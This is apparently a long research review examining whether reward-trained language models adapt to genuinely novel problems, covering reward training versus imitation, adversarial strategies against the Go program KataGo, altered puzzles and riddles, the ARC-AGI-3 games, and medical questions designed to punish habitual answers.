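The model has become much more reliable on problem A but has lost a rare way of solving problem B.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards and tested it on 821 unseen competition problems. The share it solved in a single attempt rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, but the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once, and a reward-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The base model also assigned high probability to the solutions that the reward-trained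 model wrote. Yue and colleagues conclude that reward training made correct solutions more frequent without adding new ways of reasoning.

A model of the same size that was trained to copy solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each had. In this comparison, imitation widened the range of problems a model could solve and reward training did not, which is the opposite of what Sutton's argument would suggest. This is probably because DeepSeek-R1 knew more than the base model.

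There is stronger evidence that reward training fails to widen a model's range than that it narrows it. When Yue and colleagues compared six reward methods, three matched or slightly exceeded the base model at 256 attempts, scoring 69.2% to 69.7% against its 69.1%. The clear decline appeared with longer training. Checking only final answers also gives credit to solutions that are right by luck. Yue and colleagues read solutions to some of the hardest problems and found sound reasoning for most, but one of the two solutions they print as correct reaches the right answer, 73, through two arithmetic errors of 100 that cancel out.

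Pass@256 also measures something different from expertise. A doctor who found the right diagnosis once in 50 attempts, and could not tell which attempt was right, would not help a patient. Making an occasional success reliable is an improvement, but it is closer to what practice does for routine expertise than to inventing a procedure.

### Old skills in new combinations

In several replies, new abilities can come from combining skills a model already has. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues (2025) in which models first learned individual functions, such as f and g, without seeing the combination f(g(x)). If g doubles the last letter of a word and f reverses the word, then f(g("cat")) is "ttac". Reward training then helped the models learn the missing combination and apply the skill of combining functions in new settings.

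*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a less favourable result. Its problems are chains of calculations, each using the previous answer. When the examples for imitation included chains of two parts, reward training extended the skill to chains of three to five. When the examples included no chains, reward training brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part on its own. The paper acknowledges the conflict with Yuan and colleagues. One possible reason is the cold start, since the models may have differed in how often they produced a correct chain by chance.

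The choice of practice tasks also matters. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained all its models with rewards, but only some practised on problems made by joining two others. On problems that joined three, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 69.4% with this practice and 40.3% without it, and the 30-billion-parameter model solved 78.4% with it and 58.5% without. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but practising the skills separately may not be enough to teach models to combine them.

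*OMEGA* (2025) likewise found large gains on the mathematical skills that models practised, but these gains did not reliably carry over to problems combining those skills. On problems that needed a new kind of strategy, accuracy after reward training stayed near zero in most settings. This second failure matters more because the part of adaptive expertise Hatano and Inagaki cared about most was inventing new procedures.

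Results are mixed on Countdown, where players combine several given numbers into an expression that equals a target, much as in the card game. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that skills learned through reward training carried over to puzzles with more numbers and to forms of expression absent from training. The models learned expressions that split the work evenly before those that nest one step inside another, and they remained unreliable on some nested forms.

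*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, contrary to Yue and colleagues, that reward training can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model if the tasks follow a planned progression.

All these studies start from models whose earlier training differs in many ways. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by building artificial reasoning tasks and varying each training stage separately. Reward training transferred reliably to new contexts once pretraining had included a small but sufficient number of examples from those contexts. With the same total computation, adding a midtraining stage before reward training improved results on the hardest unfamiliar tasks by 10.8% over reward training alone.

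Together, these experiments favour Patel's account of the starting point. Reward training can lengthen and combine skills, sometimes without an example of the combination, but it depends heavily on what the model learned by imitation. The experiments mostly used small models and short training runs, so they cannot rule out that much longer reward training produces new methods. The proofs that leading models found in 2026 are relevant to that possibility.

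### Go programs and the surrounded ring

Learning from reward without human examples has gone furthest in board games, where it has produced new strategies and superhuman play but has not guaranteed adaptation. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned mainly by playing against itself, and people cannot normally beat it.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to defeat a fixed version of KataGo. The new program won more than 97% of their games, even though it lost to human amateurs. Its main strategy was to let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group and then surround the ring, which KataGo didn't defend until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without help from a computer.

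KataGo's own games had probably contained few such rings, because neither side had a reason to make them. It evaluated the kinds of position that self-play produced extremely well but badly misjudged this one. The robots that practised with rewards failed in a similar way when two objects swapped places. KataGo's test was harsher than ordinary novelty, though, since no human champion faces an opponent that has practised millions of moves against a frozen copy of them. But a person who lost to the ring a few times would start to look out for it, while a fixed program can lose to it indefinitely. Sutton and Javed describe this weakness.

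Further training has not removed the weakness. KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training, but Wang and colleagues could still beat the updated program. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring.

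## Puzzles whose rules are changed or withheld

KataGo lost in positions that had rarely come up in its own games, but the rules of Go had not changed. With puzzles, researchers can change the rules. In some tests they tell the solver a new rule to apply in place of a familiar one. In others the solver has to infer the rule from examples or by trial and error. Language models did badly on both kinds of test for years, but in 2026 the best of them began to solve games with unstated rules in fewer moves than people.

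### Sums in base nine

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave four commercial language models eleven tasks, first in their ordinary form and then with one condition changed, as stated in the instructions. For example, a guitar was tuned unusually, or a programming language counted positions in a list from 1 instead of 0. The method for solving each task stayed the same, so a model that had learned the method in a general form should have done about equally well on both versions.

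Addition is the clearest case. In base ten, 27 + 62 is 89. In base nine, the digits run from 0 to 8, and a column carries when it reaches nine. The right column, 7 + 2, makes nine, so the solver writes 0 and carries 1. The left column, 2 + 6 + 1, also makes nine, so the solver again writes 0 and carries 1, which gives 100. A model that repeats the familiar sum answers 89, which is not a valid number in base nine.

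The table shows how often GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, added two-digit numbers correctly. The last row shows how often it correctly named the next number after a given one, a check on whether it understood the base at all.

| GPT-4 | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering at once | 82.3% | 23.4% | 100% | 38.4% | 63.0% |
| Working step by step | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
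| Step by step, after 16 worked examples | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |
| Naming the next number | 98.0% | 90.0% | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |

GPT-4 could count in base nine, but when working step by step it scored almost 60 points lower in base nine than in base ten. When it answered immediately, it did much better in bases eight and sixteen, which programmers often use, than in nine and eleven, which are closer to ten. Much of its skill therefore seems to have come from practice with particular bases.

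The model was not reciting every answer, though, since guessing among the possible totals would almost never have given the right one. Putting sixteen worked examples in the prompt also cut the drop in base nine from 59.6 points to 11.5. Schwartz and colleagues want tests to include this kind of chance to learn.

Other tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 correctly predicted the output of short Python programs 73.5% of the time, but only 24.8% of the time when list indexing started at 1. Its accuracy on logical deduction fell less, from 98.8% to 82.7%, when the premises contradicted common sense.

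Wu and colleagues expected people to manage the altered tasks given enough time, but did not test this. Their expectation is plausible, though many adults would also make mistakes in base nine at first. The developers of the four models published little about their training, so the results cannot separate the effects of imitation from those of later training. Reward training alone does not seem to remove the problem. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small reward-trained models on questions whose premises contradicted what they had memorised. The larger model's score fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and the smaller's from 64.2% to 36.0%.

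### Hard puzzles made easy

A new rule can make a problem harder, so a drop in performance may be partly due to the added difficulty. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by making famous puzzles easier. In one of these puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

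Each meeting lowers two counts by 1 and raises the other by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. For all the chameleons to match, two counts must reach zero, which makes the difference between them zero. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, and steps of 3 cannot turn any of them into zero, so the chameleons can never all match.

Malek and colleagues changed the 13 to 15. Now each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, which turns them all maroon, so the answer is yes. The researchers made small edits like this to 97 well-known puzzles. For 64 of these, they also wrote a version with the same easy logic in a new setting. For example, the chameleons became football fans who change teams when they meet.

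The table shows six of the models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered without extended reasoning. The other four had been trained with rewards to reason at length before answering.

| Model | Original (97 puzzles) | Made easy (97) | Drop | Made easy (64 puzzles) | Made easy, new setting (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 55.7 | 33% | 52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 28.8 | 55% | 63% |
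| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 26.9 | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | 27.8 | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 30.9 | 55% | 66% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 13.4 | 75% | 80% |

The left and right halves evidently come from different scoring, so only comparisons within each half are safe. Malek and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved about 91 of the 97 originals but only 72% of the 64, and one set of answers cannot produce both results. Their text also gives a smaller gap for o3, 9.1 points, than their table implies.

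Every model did better on the easy puzzles once the new setting hid their origin. Chess experts also did better when Bilalić and colleagues removed the familiar mate. OpenAI's o1 carried material from the original puzzle into 38 of its 97 solutions, and 22 of those were near-copies of the original solution that ended in a wrong answer. But o3 improved by only 5 points with the new setting, or about three puzzles, which could be chance.

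Some reward-trained models solved the familiar version of a puzzle even when the instructions ruled it out. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025), a model was told that its problem was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs), but it took this for a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven models on 149 altered versions of 25 well-known logic puzzles and found that they also confidently gave solutions that no longer fitted.

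### Retests on the models of 2026

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea in *The Riddle Riddle* with newer models and, unlike Wu and Malek, with people. In one of their riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that three days have passed. The researchers made 30 such pairs and tested nine models on them, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A hundred adults answered six items each, with no time limit.

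| | Real riddles | Altered riddles | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% | −34.2 |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | +30.0 |

Memorisation partly explains the models' score on the real riddles. Given the first 40% of a riddle, some models continued it almost word for word. Models were more likely to solve a riddle they had memorised and less likely to solve the altered version of it. The two changes in the table therefore exaggerate the contrast between people and models, because the real riddles were new to the people but not to the models. The scores on the altered riddles are a fairer comparison, and people scored 30 points higher on those.

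People changed their approach, looking for a trick in 63.3% of the real riddles and 11.6% of the altered ones. The models looked for one in 82.7% of the real riddles and 49.7% of the altered ones. A habit of taking questions literally could still have contributed to the people's result, since that habit suits the altered riddles.

The average is a limited guide to current models because all nine answered without extended reasoning, and the prompt asked for one answer and a one-sentence explanation. It also obscures wide variation between them. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91% on both versions combined, so it must have solved at least about 82% of the altered riddles, roughly as many as people did.

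The models also had a reasonable excuse for looking for a trick, because someone who asks "How is that possible?" about an ordinary trip usually has a catch in mind. Fascendini and colleagues consider this and reply that, whether or not looking for a trick was rational, the models did not check whether the question needed one.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, published on the forum LessWrong, shows how much the wording of a test can matter. The original test, by researchers at Apple, added an irrelevant fact to school mathematics problems, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. The retest, in March 2026, used its own version of the questions because Apple had not released the originals, and it found about the same drop. But many of the supposedly irrelevant facts could reasonably have affected the answer, such as a second price for the same item. After a model from another company removed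 the ambiguous questions, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no loss.

That filter kept only 117 of 945 questions, and because a model chose them, the selection may have favoured questions that models find clear. But a second, more lenient filter gave the same result. GPT-4o was also the model in the original test, so at least in its case the improvement came from the questions.

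The drop that remains in 2026 thus depends on the test. It is close to zero for irrelevant facts in school mathematics and about 34 points for riddles that models answer immediately. Neither retest covers the base-nine sums or Malek's puzzles, or includes the strongest models of late 2026. Reasoning reduced the gap on atomic chess positions but did not close it, which suggests that some of the drop remains on harder problems.

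### Grids and games with no stated rule

In all these tests, the solver is told what has changed. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) points out that in Wu's sums, once the prompt says "base nine", there is nothing left to infer. Inferring a rule seems to be harder than applying one. In *MatheMagic* (2025), which generates arithmetic with altered meanings for numbers and operators, models did better when the prompt gave the new meanings than when they had to work them out. Even when given the meanings, they tended to revert to ordinary mathematics.

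The best-known rule-finding tests are the three versions of ARC-AGI (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence). François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first in 2019. Each of its tasks shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each at most 30 cells by 30. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, the rule might be to fill every closed outline with the colour of the single dot inside it. Each task has its own rule, so remembering the answer to another task does not help.

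The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released the second version in March 2025, keeping the grids but combining several steps in each rule. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report on the third version, people need about 30 seconds for a task from the first version and about 300 seconds for one from the second.

The third version, from March 2026, replaces the grids with small games. The player sees a picture of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy enough to work as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The player has to explore, form a theory of how the game works, guess the goal and then plan. There are 25 public games and two hidden sets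 of 55, which the foundation designed to differ from the public ones.

The score depends on the number of actions as well as on success. For each level that a model finishes, the formula is

level score = (human actions ÷ model actions)²

where the human figure is roughly the median among the people who finished that level. If people need 10 actions and the model needs 20, it scores 25%, and if it needs 100 it scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so a model that finishes only the first three of five levels at human speed gets 6/15, or 40%, for the game. Thinking costs nothing under this formula. Only moves in the game count.

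### The scores of people and models

The foundation says that people solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it on their first encounter. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes.

When the third version came out, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four leading models, at 0.50%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%. The table gives later results from the foundation's ARC Prize leaderboard.

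| Model | Date (2026) | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
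| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

DeepSeek's model did well on the grids but made almost no progress in the games, so the three versions measure different things. By July the cost of the grid tasks no longer mattered. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* calls GPT-5.6's cost per task negligible.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the run in which Astra, the largest GPT-6 model, scored 99.9% cost $18,817. That is about $340 for each of the 55 games, compared with about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, for the people in the tests. But in a run at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

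The 99.9% also depended on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and controls what the model remembers between moves. In the standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it wrote, and its best score was 62.7%, at a cost of $26,098. In the harness that produced the 99.9%, it also kept its earlier reasoning. The launch tests used a setup similar to the standard harness, so the closest comparison is the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months.

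### Longer reasoning, search and practice on similar puzzles

*Longer reasoning* brought language models their first real progress. It came with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which had learned through reward training to reason at length. The foundation reports that models which answer without extended reasoning still do poorly on version 1, seven years after its release. These models come closest to showing what imitation does alone, though most have had some later training too. The reasoning in o1 and o3 counts as adaptation, because the model forms a rule that nobody gave it, checks it against the examples and drops it if it fails. But reward training seems to have made models good at this.

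Astra's results complicate this a little. In the standard harness, its score rose from 17.5% at the low reasoning setting to 62.7% at the highest. In the harness that preserved its earlier reasoning, every setting scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, including the one with reasoning switched off. Access to its earlier reasoning mattered more than how long it reasoned before each move.

*Search over many attempts* is older. The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted. In a preview of the third version, the two best entries tried as many moves as they could to find a win by chance, and the better one scored 12.58%. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) explains that the contest's time limits allowed up to 96,000 moves in a game. Hatano and Inagaki expected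 this kind of trial and error from people who lack understanding, and it is not adaptation in their sense. The scoring formula was meant to expose it, so a program gets 0.01% on a level if it needs 5,000 actions and people need 50.

A model can instead search within its own picture of the game. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, it built a program for each game. In a maze game, it started with a program for finding a path, added rules for combat and then for moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened. *Schema* (2026) also studies agents that write a program for the rules of an unknown game. Such a program lets the agent try thousands of plans without making a move, but this works only if the program has the rules right. I think building and correcting such a program should count as adaptation, and it is the closest any of these tests comes to a new procedure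 for new conditions.

*Training on similar puzzles* is the doubtful case. A developer can repeatedly ask a model to invent and solve ARC tasks, check the answers by program, and train the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of tasks, a hidden test puzzle may be only a new example of a familiar kind, which the model can solve with a very broad routine. The foundation believes that this happened with the first two versions of ARC, by accident or on purpose. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think referred in its reasoning to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the usual ARC colour codes, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the codes. This shows that the model had seen ARC material, but not how much of its score came from that.

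Some competition entries adjusted the model's parameters on the examples in the test task. This technique reached 53.5% on version 1 in 2024. It is a way of learning from a new problem, although the 2025 winner, which scored 24% on version 2, combined it with training on artificial puzzles.

### Objections to the games

Language models read a game's picture as a long list of cell values, so a low score could reflect trouble seeing the game rather than learning it. *DiG-bench* (2026) tested this with text versions of five public games. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the hidden games, cleared every level of all five, and people no longer had an advantage in the number of moves.

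In its report, the foundation disputes that format was the obstacle. With a harness from researchers at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game, so it could evidently cope with the format. But that harness let the model use code to extract information from earlier pictures, which may be the help with seeing that it needed. The text games are also an imperfect control, since they only approximated the originals and the public games are easier than the hidden ones. Both results suggest that the launch scores understated what models could learn. But Claude still scored 0.0% on another game with the Duke harness, so format was not the whole problem.

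Other objections concern the comparison with people. The testers played each game once, without a scratch pad or a code interpreter, in 90-minute sessions of about nine games. They earned $5 for each game they solved and nothing extra for using few moves, so they had little reason to stop and think before pressing a key. The formula counts only moves, which gives an advantage to a model that reasons for a long time between them. The human baseline also leaves out everyone who gave up on a level, which makes people look better. No one has found a way to equalise people's years of practice with objects, games and screens with a model's training on internet text.

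Targeted training is the hardest objection to settle. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but does not say whether the model practised on games of this kind. ARC Prize does not report scores on the public games as official results, because a system that replays human moves gets 100% on them. The hidden games Astra played have never been published, but ARC Prize has to send them to the developers' servers to test a model, and it acknowledges a small risk of leaks. Even without a leak, a model could practise intensively on invented games.

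Astra's small number of moves doesn't rule out practice on similar games, since a player who had seen thousands of them would also need few. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that it shows general intelligence, partly because every game has fixed rules and a definite goal. Only the developers could measure how much of the rise came from such practice.

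## Medical questions that punish the habitual answer

The ARC games require almost no outside knowledge, whereas medicine requires a great deal. Language models clearly have medical knowledge. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports that GPT-5 correctly answered 95.84% of the questions in MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from American medical licensing exams. But such exams mostly reward the usual answer to a typical set of symptoms, so researchers have built tests in which a case looks typical but the usual answer is wrong.

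### A patient without a brain

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions meant to trigger the Einstellung effect. In one question, a patient who is described as having no brain takes an anticoagulant, a drug that makes bleeding more likely. Medical texts often mention anticoagulants together with bleeding in the brain, so a solver who relies on association will suspect a brain bleed even though the patient has no brain.

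One question describes a lethargic patient who has no brain and whose EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, is abnormal. The right response is to ask for more history, because the question doesn't say how long the patient has been lethargic, and the lethargy may not be new. GPT-4o instead took the abnormal EEG as a sign of possible bleeding, although nobody without a brain could have a normal one.

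The logic is a little looser than Kim and colleagues suggest. Doctors use "intracranial haemorrhage" for bleeding anywhere inside the skull, including outside the brain tissue, so having no brain does not strictly rule it out. Asking for the history is still sensible.

In some other questions, a lab value is just past the usual treatment threshold, but the context makes that threshold irrelevant. In 53 of the 100 questions, one option is to seek more information, which tests whether the solver notices that there isn't enough to act on. When a question involved a blood pressure reading from an amputated limb, OpenAI's o1 suggested repeating the measurement on the forehead with a special cuff, which doesn't exist. GPT-4o also missed a question where the correct first step was to try to wake a patient who seemed unconscious.

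The questions don't require specialist knowledge. Kim and colleagues kept a question only if at least two of three physicians thought a medical school graduate could reasonably answer it. Five other physicians took the test online within two hours and averaged 66%. The best models available around the end of 2024 scored 52% (DeepSeek-R1), 50% (DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 48% (o1).

The two DeepSeek models are the most useful pair for comparing kinds of training because they learned from similar text, but R1 then went through much more reward training than V3. Their 2-point difference in score is too small to be meaningful on 100 questions, so R1's extra reward training seems to have helped little on these questions.

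Five physicians are a small comparison group. Kim and colleagues give a standard error of 5.3 points for the physicians' average. If that describes the variation between physicians, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 81% and just includes R1's score. But their statistical test found the physicians significantly better than every model.

The more serious weakness is that the questions have no matched routine versions. For the question about a patient without a brain, the routine version would describe the same patient with a brain. Kim and colleagues found that models scored far higher on 254 ordinary clinical questions, but those were different questions, and they report no physician scores on them. They also note that 66% is about what doctors usually score on specialty exams. This hints that the traps lowered the physicians' scores only a little, but the comparison is too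 indirect to rely on.

Kim and colleagues checked whether the questions themselves were at fault. On 20 of the 100 questions, most of the physicians answered incorrectly. The physicians averaged 36% on those 20 and 73% on the rest, while R1 scored 51% on the 20, almost the same as its overall result. R1 was consistently right on nine of them and consistently wrong on eight. Kim and colleagues argue that faulty questions would have produced inconsistent answers. That is true of ambiguous questions, but if the answer key is wrong, good solvers will consistently be marked wrong. Their stronger evidence is that they read through the eight questions R1 consistently missed and found no systematic flaw.

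Each model also answered every question 15 times, with the patient's age changed by a few days each time. The models tended to repeat an answer even when it was wrong, so a user usually could not have spotted the error by asking twice.

### None of the other answers

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did use matched pairs. They replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". In the paper's printed example, this replaced "Reassurance". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of the questions, and six models answered both versions of those. The table shows the two models whose accuracy fell least and the one whose accuracy fell most.

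| Model | Original questions | Correct option replaced | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 points |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 points |

The other three, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, lost between 26 and 37 points. R1 and o3-mini had learned to reason at length through reward training, while Llama's training relied far more on imitation. The ranking suggests that imitation leaves a model more dependent on familiar options, but these models differ in many other ways.

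*Context Matching is not Reasoning* (Wen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) offers a better-matched comparison of three models with versions of the same models further trained to reason at length. Two of those versions learned by copying the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Wen and colleagues picked questions that all the large models had answered correctly, then removed the correct answer. Every model often chose one of the remaining wrong options, and the models without extended reasoning did so more. In a harder version, "none of the above" appeared only in the instructions and not among the options. Most models then gave the right response less than 40% of the time, and the ability to reason at length made the results worse.

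Accuracy on this kind of question can fall for reasons other than habit, because rejecting every option is harder than recognising the right one. Suppose a solver always picks the correct option when it is there, but would accept any given wrong option one time in ten if judging it alone. When the correct option is removed, the solver rejects all three wrong ones only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the time, so its accuracy falls by 27 points without any influence from habit.

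Exam conventions also matter, because licensing questions often ask for the most appropriate step among those listed, so test-takers learn to choose the best available option. The clinician accepted only 68 of the 100 altered questions, presumably because many of the other 32 still had a defensible answer among the remaining options. Some of the 68 may be borderline too.

The original scores may also be too high, because MedQA and its answers have been public for years and models may remember some of them. A physician who reviewed a sample of MedQA for *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) found questions that nobody can properly answer, because they refer to a photograph or heart tracing missing from the dataset. A model can get these right only by recalling the answer or guessing from the rest of the case. If recall raised the original scores, part of each drop comes from contamination.

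Neither study tested people. Wen and colleagues expect that people would do well, because they think people mainly struggle to remember medical knowledge, while models mainly struggle to apply it. They also acknowledge that people have exam habits too, and that adding "none of the above" to a question that still lists the correct answer would mislead many people.

### Pairs of cases with opposite diagnoses

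The largest of these tests, *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), has 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The two cases in a pair are nearly identical, but a change in the decisive evidence changes the diagnosis. In an invented example, a patient has chest pain and breathlessness in both cases. In the control case, one leg is also swollen, which points to a blood clot in the lung. In the trap case, the leg is normal and the patient's fingers tingle during sudden attacks of fear, which points to panic attacks.

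Chen and colleagues measure how often a model sticks to the old diagnosis:

trap rate = trap cases answered with the control's diagnosis ÷ control cases answered correctly

Only pairs whose control case the model solved enter the calculation.

GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3% of the control cases correctly. In the trap cases paired with those, it repeated the old diagnosis 51.9% of the time, which is its trap rate. For every 54 control cases it solved, it repeated the old diagnosis in about 28 of the matching trap cases, gave the correct new one in 16 and named a third disease in 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved almost as many control cases, 53.6%, but had a trap rate of 60.9%. DeepSeek-R1 solved 42.2% and had a trap rate of 46.1%. In more than a third of its errors, GPT-5 missed the decisive symptom. In the rest, it identified the symptom but either analyzed it too little or explained it away.

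These figures look less damning given how Chen and colleagues chose the cases. They took computer-generated patients from DDXPlus and kept only those whose correct diagnosis and closest rival had probabilities within half a percentage point of each other. Even the control cases are therefore hard, and GPT-5, which scores about 96% on MedQA, solves little more than half of them. In Bilalić's chess problems, by contrast, every expert saw the smothered mate at once.

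Tossing a coin between the two rival diagnoses would give 50% accuracy on the control cases and a 50% trap rate, not far from GPT-5's 54.3% and 51.9%. GPT-5 did lean towards the old diagnosis, choosing it 64% of the time when it named one of the two rivals in a trap case. But this lean is weaker than the trap rate at first suggests, and some of GPT-5's trouble is probably difficulty in telling similar diseases apart.

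A model can have a low trap rate and still do poorly. Lingshu-7B, a small medical model, had a trap rate of only 36.7%, but it solved just 15% of the control cases and got both cases right in only 3% of the pairs. Its wrong answers were spread over more diseases. Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models have stronger habits and so are more easily trapped. But GPT-5 and Gemini may have higher trap rates partly because weaker models' errors are more scattered.

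The published figures are also not enough to calculate the drop in accuracy from control cases to trap cases. GPT-5 solved both cases in 15.8% of pairs, but Chen and colleagues do not report how many trap cases it solved in pairs where it failed the control. Its accuracy on trap cases could therefore be anywhere from 16% to 61%.

Language models built much of the test. One turned each patient's data into a first-person story, and another swapped the decisive evidence to make the trap case. A pair stayed in the test if at least two of GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that the trap case pointed to the new diagnosis. All three models later took the test. Four experienced physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and accepted 96.1%. If the other 3,883 pairs are equally good, about 150 of them are faulty, too few to explain trap rates around 50%. But judging whether a proposed diagnosis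 fits is easier than finding it, and Chen and colleagues do not report how physicians would do on the test itself.

The committee's role may even strengthen the test. At least two of the three models accepted the new diagnosis when shown it, yet none got both cases right in more than 16% of pairs. The models may have had the knowledge but failed to use it unprompted.

Chen and colleagues also built a system that makes the model Qwen3-32B list the patient's symptoms separately from its first guess and look for evidence against each candidate disease. This lowered the model's trap rate from 43.5% to 38.3%. A version that could also consult worked cases from a training set lowered it to 33.8%. That version solved 69.5% of the control cases, up from 40.3%, but it solved both cases in only 24.2% of the pairs.

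### Retests with newer models

Warner and colleagues tested 61 models on mARC-QA in a study published in May 2026. The average score was 36.8%, compared with 78.4% on MedQA. That average is a poor guide to the best models because it includes many small ones, some with only about 3 billion parameters. It also doesn't prove that the models answered out of habit, since the average was only about 24% on MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions with no deliberate traps.

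The study does show how unstable scores on 100 questions can be. When Warner and colleagues shuffled the answer options, the score of xAI's Grok 4 varied by 11 points between runs, compared with 2 points when the order was fixed. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each varied by 5 points with shuffling. The order would not affect a solver who had worked out the answer, so a small part of these models' performance still depends on it. These shifts are also as large as the gaps between the best models in the original study.

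When Warner and colleagues set OpenAI's gpt-oss models to reason for longer, scores improved on all but two tests. One of those two tested whether a model recognises that none of the options is correct.

These results predate GPT-6 and the other strong models of late 2026. A high mARC-QA score from one of those models would be hard to interpret, because Kim and colleagues published their questions and the model may have trained on them.

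Evidence on the models of mid-2026 is less direct. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) tests how well models audit medical reasoning using patients' records. All sixteen systems it tested, including ones built on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, scored lower on cases where the evidence seems lacking or ambiguous than on cases where the answer is yes. The "seek more information" questions test for the same kind of weakness, although some of the gap may arise because such cases are harder for anyone.

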